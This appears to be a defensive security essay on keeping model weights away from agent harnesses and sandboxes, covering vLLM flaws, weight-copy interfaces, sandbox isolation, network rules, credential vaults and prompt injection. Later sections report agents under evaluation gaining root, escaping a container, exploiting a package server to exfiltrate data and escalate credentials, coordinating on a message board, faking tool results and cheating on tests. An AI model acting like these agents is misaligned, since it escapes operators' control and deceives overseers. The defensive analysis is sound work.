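These calls provide a way to copy the model, which a weight host should never offer to the outside. In LMSYS's example of the first method, the command that starts the source server includes no option for weight sharing. Even an operator who has never heard of R-Fork should therefore check that the calls cannot be reached from outside.

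The speed of the transfer matters as much as whether it is possible. At RAND's example output cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reuses R-Fork's loading mechanism to update trillion-parameter models during training, and a model that size is also a terabyte at one byte per parameter. vLLM (2026) has its own interface for receiving weights from a training program.

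LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a newer feature that keeps the copy on the same machine. A separate background process holds the weights in GPU memory, and a restarted engine attaches to them. For Ling-2.6-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters, this cut the loading step from nearly seven minutes to under a second. The feature is off by default and opens no new path for copying weights off the machine, but it adds a second process that holds the weights and a local connection through which other programs can use them. This is harmless on a dedicated weight host but riskier on one that also runs tools.

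A seven-minute saving on every restart is worth keeping unless there is a good reason to give it up. An operator can keep both features by allowing weights to pass only between weight hosts, on a network that no other machine can join.

### The network behind the weight hosts

The largest models need that private network anyway because they do not fit on one machine. The machines holding the weights exchange intermediate results for every token and sometimes pass KV caches to one another. vLLM's documentation describes all of this traffic as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Much of the traffic goes through PyTorch's communication software, which omits authorization for speed, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. One component of that software can listen on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single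 machine.

Other engines also rely on a private network. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* says that its model server has no access control or encryption on its request ports, and it refers operators to firewalls and network settings. If an intruder gets onto the network, little else protects the machines on it. Three flaws made public in 2025 show what an intruder there could do.

The most serious flaw, listed in NVD as *CVE-2025-30165*, allowed code execution when vLLM's old V0 engine split a model's layers across several hosts. The secondary hosts received messages from the primary host in pickle, a Python format that can run code when unpacked. An attacker who controlled the primary host or redirected traffic on the local network could therefore take over all the secondary hosts. vLLM's maintainers decided against a fix because it would have required extensive changes and V0 had been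 off by default since version 0.8.0. They recommended using a secure network instead. The newer V1 engine does not have the flaw.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) repeats the decision not to fix the flaw but also lists version 0.10.0 as "fixed" and 0.9.2 as the last affected release, perhaps because the vulnerable code was gone by then. Either way, anyone still running V0 on an older version won't get a patch and must upgrade or rely on the network for protection.

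CVE-2025-30202 affected vLLM deployments that ran across several machines, whatever requests they served. The primary host published internal messages on a port open on every network interface, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* warns that anyone with network access could listen to users' requests. Red Hat and NVD both score the flaw at 7.5 out of 10, but Red Hat sees a high threat to confidentiality and none to availability, while NVD sees a high threat to availability and none to confidentiality. Red Hat says none of its products have the flaw and offers no workaround that meets its standards. Its notice doesn't name a fixed version of vLLM, so an operator has to look for one in vLLM's own advisories.

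The third flaw made a setting meant to limit access ineffective. Operators who used V0 with PyNcclPipe, a component that moves KV caches between machines, could specify a private address with `--kv-ip`. NVD's *CVE-2025-47277* explains that PyTorch's listening service accepted connections on all interfaces regardless of that address. The flaw exposed KV caches, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* notes that this kind of unsafe unpacking typically leads to code execution. Red Hat rated it only Moderate, partly because its products restrict vLLM machines to an isolated network by default. The flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and version 0.8.5 makes the service listen only on the private address.

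The V1 engine also had a vulnerability in its KV-cache transfers. According to vuln.today, vLLM versions 0.9.2 to 0.23.x had an optional connector that a user could exploit through an ordinary request. The weight host would connect to a machine of the user's choice and expose that request's KV cache to it. vLLM's developers removed the connector in version 0.24.0. The attacker did not need access to the private network, so the operator would have had to block outgoing connections as well as keep strangers off that network.

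### What a separate tool host would have prevented

Moving an agent's tools to another machine would have stopped surprisingly few of these attacks.

| Weakness | Would a separate tool host help? | What else would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Demo Python interpreter | Yes | Leaving the tool option off |
| Tool-call parser | No | Parsing at the gateway |
| Fetching users' addresses | No | Downloading elsewhere and blocking outgoing connections |
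| Picture decoding | No | Decoding on a machine without weights |
| Code in model files | No | Loading only reviewed files |
| Open ports between weight hosts | Only if the attack starts from a tool | An isolated network |
| Calls that copy or replace weights | Only if the attack starts from a tool | A proxy with an approved list, plus administrator keys |

The last two rows depend on where the tool host sits in the network. vLLM warns that code in its demo container could attack the unprotected services that weight hosts use to communicate with each other. Code in a sandbox on another machine could do the same unless the operator keeps the sandbox's network separate from the weight hosts' network.

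A narrow token interface would have prevented more, and the flaws in vLLM's gRPC service are some evidence of this. In the examples vuln.today collected, one malformed request could crash the engine, for instance by including a token number larger than the vocabulary. A crash interrupts service for every user, but none of these flaws let the attacker run code or read data. The flaws in image decoding and in unpacking serialized objects could do far more damage.

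Separating the engine's jobs can also create flaws where the parts exchange data. Another vuln.today entry describes one in vLLM deployments that spread request handling over several servers and use an optional shared-memory cache for images. A user with an ordinary account could alter the data passed between request preparation and the model, and so run code in the worker process that computes the model's output. Version 0.32.0 fixes this. Operators of split services therefore have to treat prepared requests as untrusted input, even when they appear to come from their own software.

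### Agents on one's own machine

People who run agents at home or in a small office often put everything on one computer. In OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss with vLLM*, a short example script defines an agent and a weather tool, then calls a vLLM server on the same machine with "EMPTY" in place of an API key. In *Docker-vLLM (GPT OSS)-VSC*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user tried to connect coding agents in a text editor to gpt-oss-120b so that they could read and write files and use the command line. Chatting worked, but the agents could not interpret the model's tool calls.

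Some local servers do the same jobs in a single program. A pull request on GitHub lists security fixes to one that ran tools, fetched images and loaded code from model repositories. The server had run that code by default and let requests name files on the local disk. After the fixes, the user must explicitly permit model code, and the server accepts images only as web addresses or as data inside the request.

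Theft of unmodified public weights hardly matters, since the thief could download the same files for free. A break-in would still expose the user's documents, passwords and email, so the tools need a sandbox, but it can reasonably run on the same computer as the model. The user should also stop the tools from changing the weight files, because an attacker who can alter those files can influence what the agent does long after the break-in.

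Private fine-tuned models are different. If a law firm trained gpt-oss-120b on its case files, a stolen copy would give a competitor the benefit of that training and might reproduce passages from the files. The model fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a thief could upload that much data in less than two hours at 100 megabits per second.

If the firm trained only a LoRA adapter, the theft would be much faster. An adapter with 200 corrections of about 131,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, would take up about 52 megabytes and upload in roughly four seconds. The thief would need nothing else, because the base model is public. A limit on outgoing data that protects a large model well may therefore not protect an adapter.

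RAND's SL3 rule keeps weights off machines with less-secure applications, so it excludes the single workstation for such a model. On a small scale, a second computer is enough to comply with the rule. The firm could leave the engine on the GPU machine with the tool option off, and run the editor, the harness and all commands on a laptop. A proxy on the GPU machine would accept only chat requests from the laptop. Once the model files are in place, the GPU machine needs no internet connection.

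## Running the agent loop and user sessions on other machines

The law firm with two computers already runs its agent loop on a separate machine from the weights, because the harness is on the laptop. A company that serves thousands of agents can do the same with more machines. A harness needs only an ordinary processor, some memory and permission to call the gateway.

### The loop as an algorithm

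The harness works on a growing list, the history, which at first contains the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. It then repeats six steps:

1. Send the history to the gateway and wait for the model's output.
2. Add the output to the history.
3. If the output contains no tool call, show it to the user and stop.
4. Otherwise, check each tool call against the permission rules, and ask the user for approval where the rules require it.
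5. Run the permitted calls or forward them to other machines.
6. Add the results to the history, including errors and refusals, and return to step 1.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes essentially this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic describes it for its Agent SDK, which lets developers build on the loop behind its own coding agent, Claude Code. Only step 1 uses the weight host. If a user takes an hour to approve a command in step 4, the weight host does no work for that session during that hour.

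The harness also enforces limits. In the Agent SDK, a developer can cap the number of turns. Each model output counts as one turn, including the final answer, so an agent that needs 40 turns with tool calls needs a cap of at least 41, or the run ends with an error and no answer. A developer can also cap spending, but the cost of a response is known only when it arrives, so a run can exceed the cap by at least that much. Both caps are ordinary code in the harness, so they work only if nobody has tampered with it.

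Long tasks can outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. The harness then replaces older parts of the history with something shorter, a step called compaction. Codex originally asked the model for a summary in an ordinary request. It now uses a dedicated OpenAI call that returns a shortened history containing an encrypted item. The harness cannot read this item and sends it back with the next request. Bolin writes that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation but does not explain what is in it. Either way, compaction is one more request through the gateway, so the harness does not need to be near the weights to do it.

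### Why Anthropic gave up the single container

Managed Agents, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, runs this loop for customers, who define the task, the tools and the limits. Anthropic supplies the machines. The early design put the session, harness and sandbox in one container, which let the harness edit files through direct system calls and saved the engineers from designing interfaces between services.

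But when a container failed, its session was lost. When one stopped responding, the engineers had to work out why from a stream of events in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data. Anthropic says this essentially left the engineers unable to debug.

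The harness was also designed on the assumption that everything Claude worked on was in the same container as the harness. A customer who wanted an agent to use systems on a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness themselves. The credentials in the container were also an easy target, since a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment.

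### Session log, harness and sandbox

Anthropic's replacement has three parts, which communicate through a few calls.

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool, such as a command in a sandbox, and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the session log |
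| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |

If the container with the programmer's repository dies during a test run, the harness treats this as a failed tool call and passes the error to Claude. If Claude tries again, `provision` sets up a new container. The recipe restores the starting files, but edits that existed only in the old container may be lost.

If the harness crashes instead, `wake` starts another one, which reads the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. Any suitable machine can take over because nothing in the harness has to survive the crash. Anthropic does not discuss what happens if the harness crashes after a tool has acted but before `emitEvent` records the result. In that case, the log won't show whether the action happened. Repeating the action might do harm if it sent an invoice, though not if it only ran the tests.

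The log also lets users leave a session and return to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, a user can send further messages while the agent works, interrupt it, or fetch the full history later. Another call, `getEvents()`, lets the harness reread selected parts of the log, so compaction removes older messages from the model's context without destroying them. All of this happens on machines without weights. The drawback is that customers depend on Anthropic. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment*, a startup founder objects that the service ties them to Anthropic's tools and format.

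`execute` works the same way whether the tool is a container, a phone or a game emulator, and one harness can use several sandboxes. Anthropic started with a single container partly because earlier models couldn't choose between several environments. The drawback of the new design is that a file edit, once a direct system call, now goes through a separate service. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of the effect.

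### What the shorter wait measures

Anthropic reports that the change reduced time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first token of its response. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

In the old design, every session, even one that never used the sandbox, waited while the service started a container, copied the repository into it, booted the process and fetched pending events. Now the harness can call Claude as soon as it has the events from the log, so the first token no longer waits for the container. Anthropic's engineers write that a container starts only when a tool call needs one, while Anthropic's later post on agentic surfaces describes it starting in parallel with Claude's first reasoning.

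Anthropic reports these percentages from its own testing, without giving the underlying times or the number of sessions. They cover only the time to the first token. A session that needs a sandbox may still wait for one at its first tool call, so the whole task may not finish much sooner.

For protecting weights, the larger limitation is that Anthropic's post covers only the boundary between the harness and the sandbox. It describes separating the "brain" from the "hands", where the "brain" includes both Claude and the harness. The faster start comes from moving the boundary between harness and sandbox. The post gives no evidence about how Anthropic separates the harness from the weights, or what overhead that separation adds.

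Customers with private networks could run the early harness in their own environment. Anthropic is very unlikely to have sent them Claude's weights, so the harness must have been able to call the model over a network. It therefore did not need to run on the same machine as the weights, but the harnesses on Anthropic's own machines could still have had a network route to the weight hosts' storage or administration ports.

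### Loops that the provider runs

OpenAI's Responses API, the interface developers use to access its models, can also run the loop. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how this works with a hosted command line. The API service assembles the prompt, and the model returns one or more commands. The service forwards them to containers, can run several at once, and adds the output to the next request. To keep a long log from filling the context, the model sets a maximum length for each command's output, and the service cuts the middle out of anything longer. The loop ends when the model returns no more commands.

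If developers define their own tools, their application has to run the loop, as in the weather example. One product can mix the two arrangements. For instance, the Codex command-line tool runs shell commands on the user's machine but can use a web search that OpenAI provides through the API.

Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, come closer to describing how the loop is separated from the weights. They distinguish the processors that run the API from the GPUs that serve the model, and explain that users had to wait for the API processors before they could use the GPUs. The API also keeps tokenized text in memory between requests, which suggests that OpenAI, like SMG, tokenizes prompts before they reach the weight host.

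The post is about speed and does not describe which machines can connect to which, so it is unclear which ones call the web search service. When the model requests a search, Yu and Nathan write, "the inference loop blocks, calls a web search service" and adds the response to the context. If that loop ran on the GPU machines, the machines holding the weights would be opening connections to a search service. The surrounding text places the loop in the Responses API, so the call probably comes from the ordinary servers.

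### Loops on the customer's machine

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code runs on the user's machine and exchanges prompts and model outputs with a remote service over an encrypted connection. It saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the same machine, for 30 days by default. The user can reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Since Claude Code works with several companies' cloud services, it doesn't need to run near any particular host of the model weights.

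Codex's command-line tool also runs locally, and the user can direct it to any server that offers the Responses interface. The law firm could in principle use it with its own vLLM server, as long as the server's tool option stays off.

Both companies also offer their coding agents through a browser, where the session has to continue after the user closes the tab. Claude Code's web sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages or in an environment the customer operates. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's version, a worker sets up a container with the user's files and starts the harness inside it. Generated code and the harness therefore share a container, much as they did in the design Anthropic abandoned.

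That was in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advised developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and to keep the harness separate from generated code. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes. Codex Web was more than a prototype, but it ran the harness in a shared container. This put the harness and the user's files at risk, though the model was still behind the API.

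| Product | Where the loop runs | Where generated code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | User's machine | User's machine |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's virtual machines by default | Anthropic's virtual machines by default |
| Managed Agents | Anthropic's infrastructure by default, outside the sandbox | Anthropic's containers or the customer's |
| Codex command-line tool | User's machine | User's machine |
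| Codex Web, February 2026 | Container with the user's files | The same container |
| Responses API, hosted shell | OpenAI's API service | OpenAI's containers |
| Responses API, custom tools | Customer's application | Wherever the customer chooses |

When the loop runs on a customer's laptop, it is certainly separate from a proprietary model's weights, because the laptop can reach the model only through the provider's public gateway. When the provider runs the loop, outsiders have to take more on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that they run it on their own infrastructure, but outsiders cannot tell from their descriptions of these products whether those machines have any other route to the weight hosts.

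A provider could settle the question by treating its own harnesses like a customer's, putting them on a network with no route to the weight hosts and sending all their requests through the same gateway and checks. Anthropic's recent changes suggest that this is practical. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers could run the sandboxes themselves while the loop stayed with Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reported that a fully on-premise deployment was impossible. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* now also mentions an option to run the whole Managed Agents service on a customer's infrastructure. Assuming that package does not include Claude's weights, the harness can work without a privileged connection to them.

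### Forty tool calls and 41 model calls

The traffic that such a split creates is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, one at a time, and then gives its answer. This takes 41 model calls. Let the instructions, tool descriptions and request come to *s* = 10,000 tokens. The model writes *w* = 300 tokens per call, and each tool returns *r* = 2,000. If the harness resends the whole history every time, call number *k* delivers

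*s* + (*k* − 1)(*w* + *r*)

tokens to the weight host. That is 10,000 tokens for the first call and 102,000 for the last. For *n* tool calls, the total is

(*n* + 1)*s* + (*w* + *r*) · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = 41 × 10,000 + 2,300 × 820 = 2,296,000.

Only 41 × 300 = 12,300 tokens come back.

Most of the incoming text is repetition. Only 90,000 tokens come from the starting material and tool results, and the rest is either repeated or written by the model itself. The total also grows faster than the task. With 80 tool calls, it would be 8,262,000 tokens, about 3.6 times as much. The weight host can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing its work on the unchanged beginning of the text and reusing it.

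At four bytes per token, the 40-call task sends about 9.2 megabytes to the weight host and 49 kilobytes back, which is very little for a data center but can matter on a customer's slow connection. InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* measured what a client sends OpenAI during coding tasks of roughly ten turns. The client resent the history with each request, so requests grew from 2 to 38 kilobytes, and a task using GPT-5.4 sent 176 kilobytes on average.

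OpenAI's WebSocket mode keeps one connection open and stores the conversation in the API server's memory, so the client sends only what is new. In a test, this cut the average amount of data sent to 32 kilobytes, and tasks finished 29% sooner. The reduction in data follows from the design, but the time saving is less certain because the test had only three tasks, each run three times with simulated tool results.

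The API server holds this memory, so the measured saving is on the customer's side of the gateway. Yu and Nathan don't specify whether the full history still goes from the API to the GPUs. Storing the conversation on the API server is better for keeping the weights separate, because a weight host that managed user sessions would again be doing some of the work that the split moved to other machines.

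Delay is a bigger problem than bandwidth, and it matters more as models get faster. If everything outside the model and the tools adds 50 milliseconds to each call, 41 calls take about two seconds longer. At 65 tokens per second, the speed Yu and Nathan give for GPT-5.2, writing 12,300 tokens takes a little over three minutes, so two more seconds hardly matter. At 1,000 tokens per second, their target for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, writing takes about 12 seconds, and the extra two seconds add about a sixth to that time.

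OpenAI responded partly by removing calls to intermediate services, so the API contacts the inference service directly. An operator who wants a filter in front of the weights will face pressure to remove it to save time. It would be better to save time elsewhere, for example by caching tokenized text or checking only the new part of each request, as OpenAI also did.

In all 41 calls, the weight host only responds to the gateway, so the operator can block all connections from it to the outside. Its output is also small enough that an attacker who somehow made the engine write its weights into its answers would need the output of more than 20 million such tasks to copy a terabyte. A large service might soon process that many, but the attacker would still have to collect the answers.

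### What an attacker gains from a harness

An attacker who takes over a harness can call the model at will. The requests come from the right machine with valid credentials, so the gateway is unlikely to refuse them. The attacker can write any prompt, discard the developer's instructions, invent tool results and ignore the caps on turns and spending. They can also read the conversations that pass through the harness and approve tool calls that a user should have reviewed.

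A prompt injection gives an attacker less control than taking over the harness would. Text on a web page might lead the model to request an upload of the programmer's repository, but a working harness still checks that request and can refuse it. An attacker who controls the harness can bypass that check.

The weights stay inaccessible as long as the gateway forwards only ordinary text requests, refusing administrative commands and requests for hidden states.

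Bolin explains that the Codex client supplies the instructions and tool descriptions, while OpenAI's server sets the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. Someone who takes over Codex on a laptop therefore cannot remove that message or switch off the safety classifiers on OpenAI's servers. When the Responses API runs the loop itself, however, the same service validates requests and directs the tools. Unless OpenAI runs those jobs on separate machines, an attacker who breaks into the service could disable the checks as well as take over the loop.

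Moving the harness out of the sandbox also makes it a more valuable target. OpenAI recommends keeping login data, billing, audit logs, human review and recovery state on the harness's side, which protects them from generated code but exposes them to anyone who breaks into the harness. Anthropic's design somewhat limits the damage from a break-in, because the harness never receives the passwords for outside services and an intruder can add false events to the session log but not change old ones.

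A harness processes text from tools and web pages, so a flaw in its code could let an attacker run commands. Extensions are another risk. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, so a malicious MCP server running on the user's computer might be able to read the credentials Codex uses.

Customers can modify a harness that runs on their own laptop, so the provider must assume that some of these harnesses are hostile, and its public gateway has to withstand them every day. Harnesses inside the provider's network may be more dangerous if the provider trusts them more and gives them higher rate limits or fewer checks, and one of them may serve many customers.

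Limits therefore belong at the gateway as well as in the harness. Each session could have a short-lived key with its own token allowance, so a stolen key would soon stop working. For the 41-call task, an allowance of 5 million incoming and 25,000 outgoing tokens would be about twice the expected use. A separate service should issue the keys, and only in response to a logged-in user's request. Otherwise an attacker who controls the harness could keep opening new sessions, each with a fresh allowance.

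The gateway could also check for changes in the conversation history. Codex normally resends earlier messages word for word, so a request that alters the model's previous answers is worth flagging. Compaction also changes the history, so such a change is more useful as a warning than as a reason to block the request.

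## Code sandboxes and web browsers on machines without weights

If the harness allows a command, a tool machine runs it. The tool machine has to accept almost any shell command, install packages, open web pages and store the agent's working files. For the programmer with the failing tests, it would have a copy of the repository and the libraries the project needs, and it might open a forum page about the error message.

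A tool machine routinely runs unfamiliar programs, which on most servers can be a sign of a break-in because those servers run a fixed set. Packages from a public registry can run their own code during installation, and web pages can include JavaScript that runs in the browser. An operator should expect attackers to take over some sandboxes and should design the rest of the service so that they gain little from it.

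Browsers are especially risky because they decode many complicated formats from untrusted sources. Modern browsers have their own sandbox, but operators often switch it off inside a container, where it may lack the permissions it needs. Giving the browser more permissions than it needs adds to the risk. An August 2026 technical report from OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that offered no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, meaning unrestricted control of the system, and used them to change the time.

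### What an attacker has to break

The main methods of isolating code differ in how they treat the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Programs request these resources through system calls, and Linux has more than 300 of them.

A container uses the host's kernel, which gives each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, but code can escape through a single exploitable flaw in the shared kernel or a careless setting, such as one that gives the container access to the host's files.

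gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program, written mostly in the memory-safe language Go. It handles the sandboxed code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those calls can reach. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, such as package installers, and some software does not run on it.

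Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs code in a micro virtual machine, a stripped-down computer simulated in software that has its own kernel and starts in a fraction of a second. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine, because the processor's hardware enforces the boundary. To get out, the attacker would next attack either Firecracker, which imitates only a few simple devices, or KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Amazon also supplies a helper program that restricts the Firecracker process, so breaking into that process may not be enough to take over the host.

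| Method | Kernel that serves the sandboxed code | What an attacker has to break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel, or a careless setting | Very little |
| gVisor | A program on the host | gVisor, then the host's kernel through a limited set of calls | Slower system calls, some incompatible software |
| Firecracker | A separate one in each virtual machine | Firecracker and its restrictions, or KVM | Memory for each extra kernel, and a host that supports virtualization |

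Flaws in the processor itself, such as the Spectre family, can leak data across all of these boundaries.

On July 9, 2026, two agents that OpenAI was evaluating separately gained root access in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI does not report that either escaped from the virtual machine, and network rules blocked the second agent's first attempt to reach the internet. On July 19, agents under evaluation used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to break out of a container and take full control of its host machine. The container ran a shared service, but the case shows that a container gives its host little protection once such a flaw is known. OpenAI has since required micro virtual machines for all workloads in this research environment.

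### When the host also has the weights

An attacker who escapes from a sandbox on a dedicated tool host gains access to the other sandboxes there, the host's credentials and whatever the host can reach on the network. This is serious for customers whose files are in those sandboxes. On a weight host, the same escape normally gives the attacker the model as well, because root access lets them read the weight files or the inference engine's memory.

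Running tools on the same host as the model can weaken their isolation, although GPU servers often have spare processor cores and sharing a host would avoid a trip over the network. A sandbox with GPU access can send requests to the GPU's driver, which is large and runs partly inside the host's kernel. Data may also leak from the GPU's memory, as LeftoverLocals showed. According to Anthropic, Modal, a cloud company whose sandboxes work with Managed Agents, offers sandboxes with GPUs. This does not endanger Claude's weights as long as Modal's machines have no copy of them.

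A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much separate hosts can reduce the risk to weights. Suppose a service runs a million sandboxes a day and one in ten million ends in an escape, or one escape every ten days. If tools and weights share hosts, each escape exposes a model. If they are on separate hosts, and an intruder on a tool host has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting to a weight host, someone reaches the weights about once in 27 years. This result assumes that the second barrier fails independently of the first, so a password that works on both networks would undo most of the gain.

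### Network rules for tool machines

The second barrier consists mainly of rules about which machines can connect to which. A clean split needs at least these:

1. Tool machines have no route to the weight hosts, their storage or their administration ports. They don't need one, because the harness makes the model calls.
2. Sandboxes cannot connect to one another, to internal systems or to the cloud provider's metadata service.
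3. All traffic to the outside goes through a proxy that allows only listed sites. A firewall blocks everything else, including direct name lookups, which can carry data out.
4. No reusable credentials enter the sandbox.

The operator has to enforce these rules from outside the sandbox, because an attacker with root access can change any setting inside it. If a program in the sandbox needs to call a model, perhaps because the agent is testing a chatbot, it can use the public gateway with its own limited key.

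Supporting services can undermine all four rules. OpenAI's research sandboxes had no direct internet access, but many could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory had internet access so it could fetch packages, and agents exploited flaws in it to make it send other requests on their behalf. Many sandboxes also shared one Artifactory credential, and agents could leave files on the server for others to read, so sandboxes that weren't connected to each other could exchange messages.

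A package server is therefore as exposed as the sandboxes that use it. It should be on its own network, with a separate read-only credential for each sandbox and permission to fetch only from named registries. OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from this environment. The company now wants two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster, and controls that stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries.

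Data can also leak through a permitted site if that site accepts uploads. In the July incident, agents stored private data from Hugging Face in public datasets there. A proxy that can inspect requests could allow downloads from such a site and refuse uploads, though an agent meant to publish code would need an exception.

Anthropic's Managed Agents applies several of these rules. Customers can choose "limited networking", which restricts the sandbox to listed hosts, with an option to allow package registries and code hosts. Pluto Security, which tested the service, found that all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that checks a signed token and inspects encrypted connections. Programs in the sandbox could not bypass the proxy by changing their settings, because the container cannot look up hostnames directly and a firewall blocks direct outgoing connections.

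Pluto also found weaknesses. Any program in the sandbox can read the token, which contains session identifiers, information about the customer's organization and the full list of permitted hosts. The list included six hosts that the customer had not chosen, including a staging endpoint (normally used to test changes before release). Pluto considers such additions normal because the sandbox has to communicate with Anthropic's platform. But an intruder can also send requests to those hosts, so they need to be as secure as the public gateway.

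The biggest weakness is that the sandbox has full outbound internet access unless the customer selects limited networking. That alone doesn't expose Claude's weights, but it makes it much easier for a hijacked agent to send the customer's files out.

### The credential vault and its proxy

An agent that handles email or code repositories needs access to accounts, but a sandbox is a poor place to keep the passwords. Anthropic regarded narrowly limited credentials as an obvious precaution, but noted that they depend on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with them, which may fail as the model improves. Keeping the passwords in the vault avoids that assumption.

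When Claude requests a call to a tool that uses MCP, the call goes to a proxy along with a token for the session. The proxy uses the token to fetch the real credential from the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result. According to Anthropic, the vault stores credentials under envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the credential and another key encrypts that key. Retrieving a credential requires a signed request.

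Anthropic's engineers first described a different method for Git, the system programmers use to store and share versions of code. It uses a repository's access token to copy the code when the sandbox starts, then connects the token to the local Git settings so that Claude can upload changes without handling it. In an ordinary Git setup, that could leave the token in a file inside the sandbox. Anthropic later wrote that GitHub tokens are also kept in the vault. Pluto reports that vault secrets never enter the sandbox and calls this the platform's strongest security property.

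The vault stops an attacker from stealing a credential but not from using it through the agent. If text on a web page leads Claude to send an email from the user's account, the request reaches the proxy as a permitted call from a valid session. The proxy therefore also needs to limit actions, for example by letting an agent read a mailbox but requiring a person's approval before it sends anything. A logged-in browser also keeps a cookie, normally inside the sandbox, that often works as well as a password. Giving the agent a separate account with few rights is safer than letting it use the user's own.

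Other companies place the same functions elsewhere. Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox, which could protect ordinary programs as well as MCP tools. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the agent loop, while Cloudflare runs the sandboxes and browsers and controls outgoing traffic.

OpenAI's research environment had a shared Artifactory credential that was meant only for installing packages, but agents exploited a flaw that let them exchange it for administrator rights. OpenAI had to remove the shared credential from new workloads.

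Of these designs, running the sandboxes at another company protects the weights best. An intruder at Cloudflare is still outside Anthropic's network and has to get in like any other attacker on the internet. But customers have more work to do, because Anthropic's *Security model* makes those who host their own sandboxes responsible for hardening them and restricting their outgoing traffic.

### Hostile text in tool output

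Even with these rules, text from a web page reaches the weight host, because tool results become part of the next model call. The inference engine receives that text as tokens and does not run it as commands. The text can't expose the weights this way, because the model returns only tokens and has no tool for opening its own files. But the text can influence what the model writes next, including its tool calls.

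The author of a malicious page can do at most what the agent's tools and permissions allow. For the weights to stay safe, those tools must not include anything that manages weight hosts or their storage. If a company gave a customer support agent the administration tool that its engineers use, a stranger could in principle reach the weights by emailing the agent, however carefully the company had separated the machines.

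Browser tools often return screenshots as well as text. Decoding the screenshots runs images from unknown pages through the same software that caused several of vLLM's flaws, which is another reason to decode images on a machine that doesn't hold the weights.

The July incident is unusual evidence of how strongly text from a tool can influence a model. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory as a message board and read each other's requests there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognized it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

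Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and over a thousand transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which researches AI safety. During the main period of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% joined in.

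This differed from the usual prompt injection in that no outsider planted the messages, the agents ran without many of OpenAI's usual safeguards, and most had their own reason to join, since they were looking for ways to cheat on their tests. Some agents refused. OpenAI still considers agents adopting other agents' goals one of the causes, and it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

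Hostile text could also influence the models that check on agents. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the agent's perspective. An operator who has a second model review tool calls should therefore not rely on that model alone.

Tool output may also be false. Some agents learned to run one command while appearing to run another, and Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe the same events, since a log can accurately record a false answer from a sandbox. To know what a sandbox did, an operator needs records from outside it, such as the proxy's traffic log.

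Checks on the agent's behaviour can reduce the danger. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, attacks on infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer in some tests. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards on a known incident. Neither safeguard blocks the path a malicious page would use.

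### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

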